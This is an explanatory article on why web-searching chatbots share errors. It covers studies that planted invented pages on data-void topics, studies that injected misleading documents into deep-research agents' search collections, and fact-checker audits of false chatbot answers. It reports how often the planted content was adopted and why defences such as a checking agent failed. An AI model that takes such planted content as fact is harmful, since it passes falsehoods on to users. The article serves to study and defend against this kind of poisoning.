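Chatbots misread the right page less often than they use the wrong one. In the Stanford-led audit of news questions, Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 3.3% of errors to misunderstanding the right source. When a chatbot found a page on the same topic with different details, it usually reported that page accurately. Two chatbots that use the same wrong page are therefore likely to give the same wrong answer.

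### When chatbots read the same false page

Some topics have so little written about them that one page can determine a chatbot's answer. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page of harmless invented information on each of 56 such topics. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics, and took the pages down afterward.

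The pages turned up in 31% of 504 answers. The rates for the three chatbots ranged from 30% to 33%, so switching to another chatbot offered little protection. If two chatbots repeated the invented information about a topic, they were both relying on the same page, so their agreement added no evidence that the information was true. Some topics were also much easier to manipulate than others, which suggests the chatbots tended to fail on the same ones.

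About 73% of the answers that used the invented content gave no warning about it. Expressing doubt in the question had little effect on how often the content appeared, but it made warnings more common. Among answers that used the content, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral.

Searching more sources doesn't necessarily protect a system from a false one. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested *deep research* agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They added misleading documents to a private collection that the agents searched alongside ordinary web results. Without these documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusions. On average over six set-ups, 54.7% did with one misleading document and 58.3% with five.

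Before the experiment, five models with web search checked each document separately, and the researchers kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents, so the same model could reject a document when asked to check it and adopt its conclusion when writing a report.

Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this on one of the systems by telling it to verify its evidence and having another agent check the finished report. Depending on the model, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion without these defences, and 15% to 62% did with both. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it.

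### Shared errors about real claims

Tests with invented topics and planted documents show what errors can happen, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Full Fact's August 2026 analysis covers false claims that were already circulating. In five months, the charity recorded 39 major chatbot errors, 33 of them before it had published an article on the claim. By a count of its list, chatbots from at least two companies gave the same false answer in 12 of those 33 cases. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission.

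These matches don't show that the chatbots had read the same false page. Most of the 12 cases were about whether a picture or video showed what a post claimed, and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions always match. OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. The evidence of a false source is clearer in another case, where a Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles.

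When chatbots agree on an error, a reliable new page can lead some of them to correct it. After Full Fact published its article on the Artemis picture, Grok and one Gemini model used it to answer correctly, while two other Gemini models repeated the error. Someone comparing chatbots would then have seen a new disagreement. In breaking news, the pages that could expose an error may not exist yet.

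Evidence on how often chatbots repeat false claims from the web is mixed. The Decoder reports an audit of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as the chatbots gained live web search, refusals fell from 31% of responses to zero, false answers rose from 18% to 35%, and the share of responses that correctly rejected a false claim also rose.

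A later test by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR was more favourable. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so they don't measure how much chatbots improved in that year.

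### Choosing a check

The checks differ in what they add to a set of matching answers, and so in which errors they can find:

| Check | Information it adds | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite claim | The model's verdict on the complement | Falsehoods that the model maintains consistently |
| Comparison of reasons | Whether the explanations support each other | Errors with one familiar justification |
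| Internal states | Signs of doubt that the answer leaves out | Errors on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Counter-evidence | Documents that may oppose the answer | Errors that the model defends or the collection can't correct |
| Web search | Documents about the question | False or outdated claims on the pages it finds |

Only counter-evidence and web search can supply a fact that none of the models has learned. For example, a model trained before March 2026 could only have guessed the name of PayPal's new chief executive, however it was questioned. The other checks can still show that a model has weak grounds for its answer, which is useful when no good document exists.

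Searching for counter-evidence also finds different documents than an ordinary search does. A search for the causes of pneumonia could return pages that support the common answer, while a search for reasons to doubt that answer led the model to hospital infections. The control tests suggest that asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for searching for counter-evidence, at least with a model like Qwen3-8B, because the question adds no new evidence.

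Most people can't see a chatbot's internal states, but they can ask it about the opposite claim, request evidence against its answer and open the pages it cites. If two chatbots agree but cite the same page, or two pages that copied the same original, the user has only one source, and checking it will usually be more informative than asking a third chatbot.
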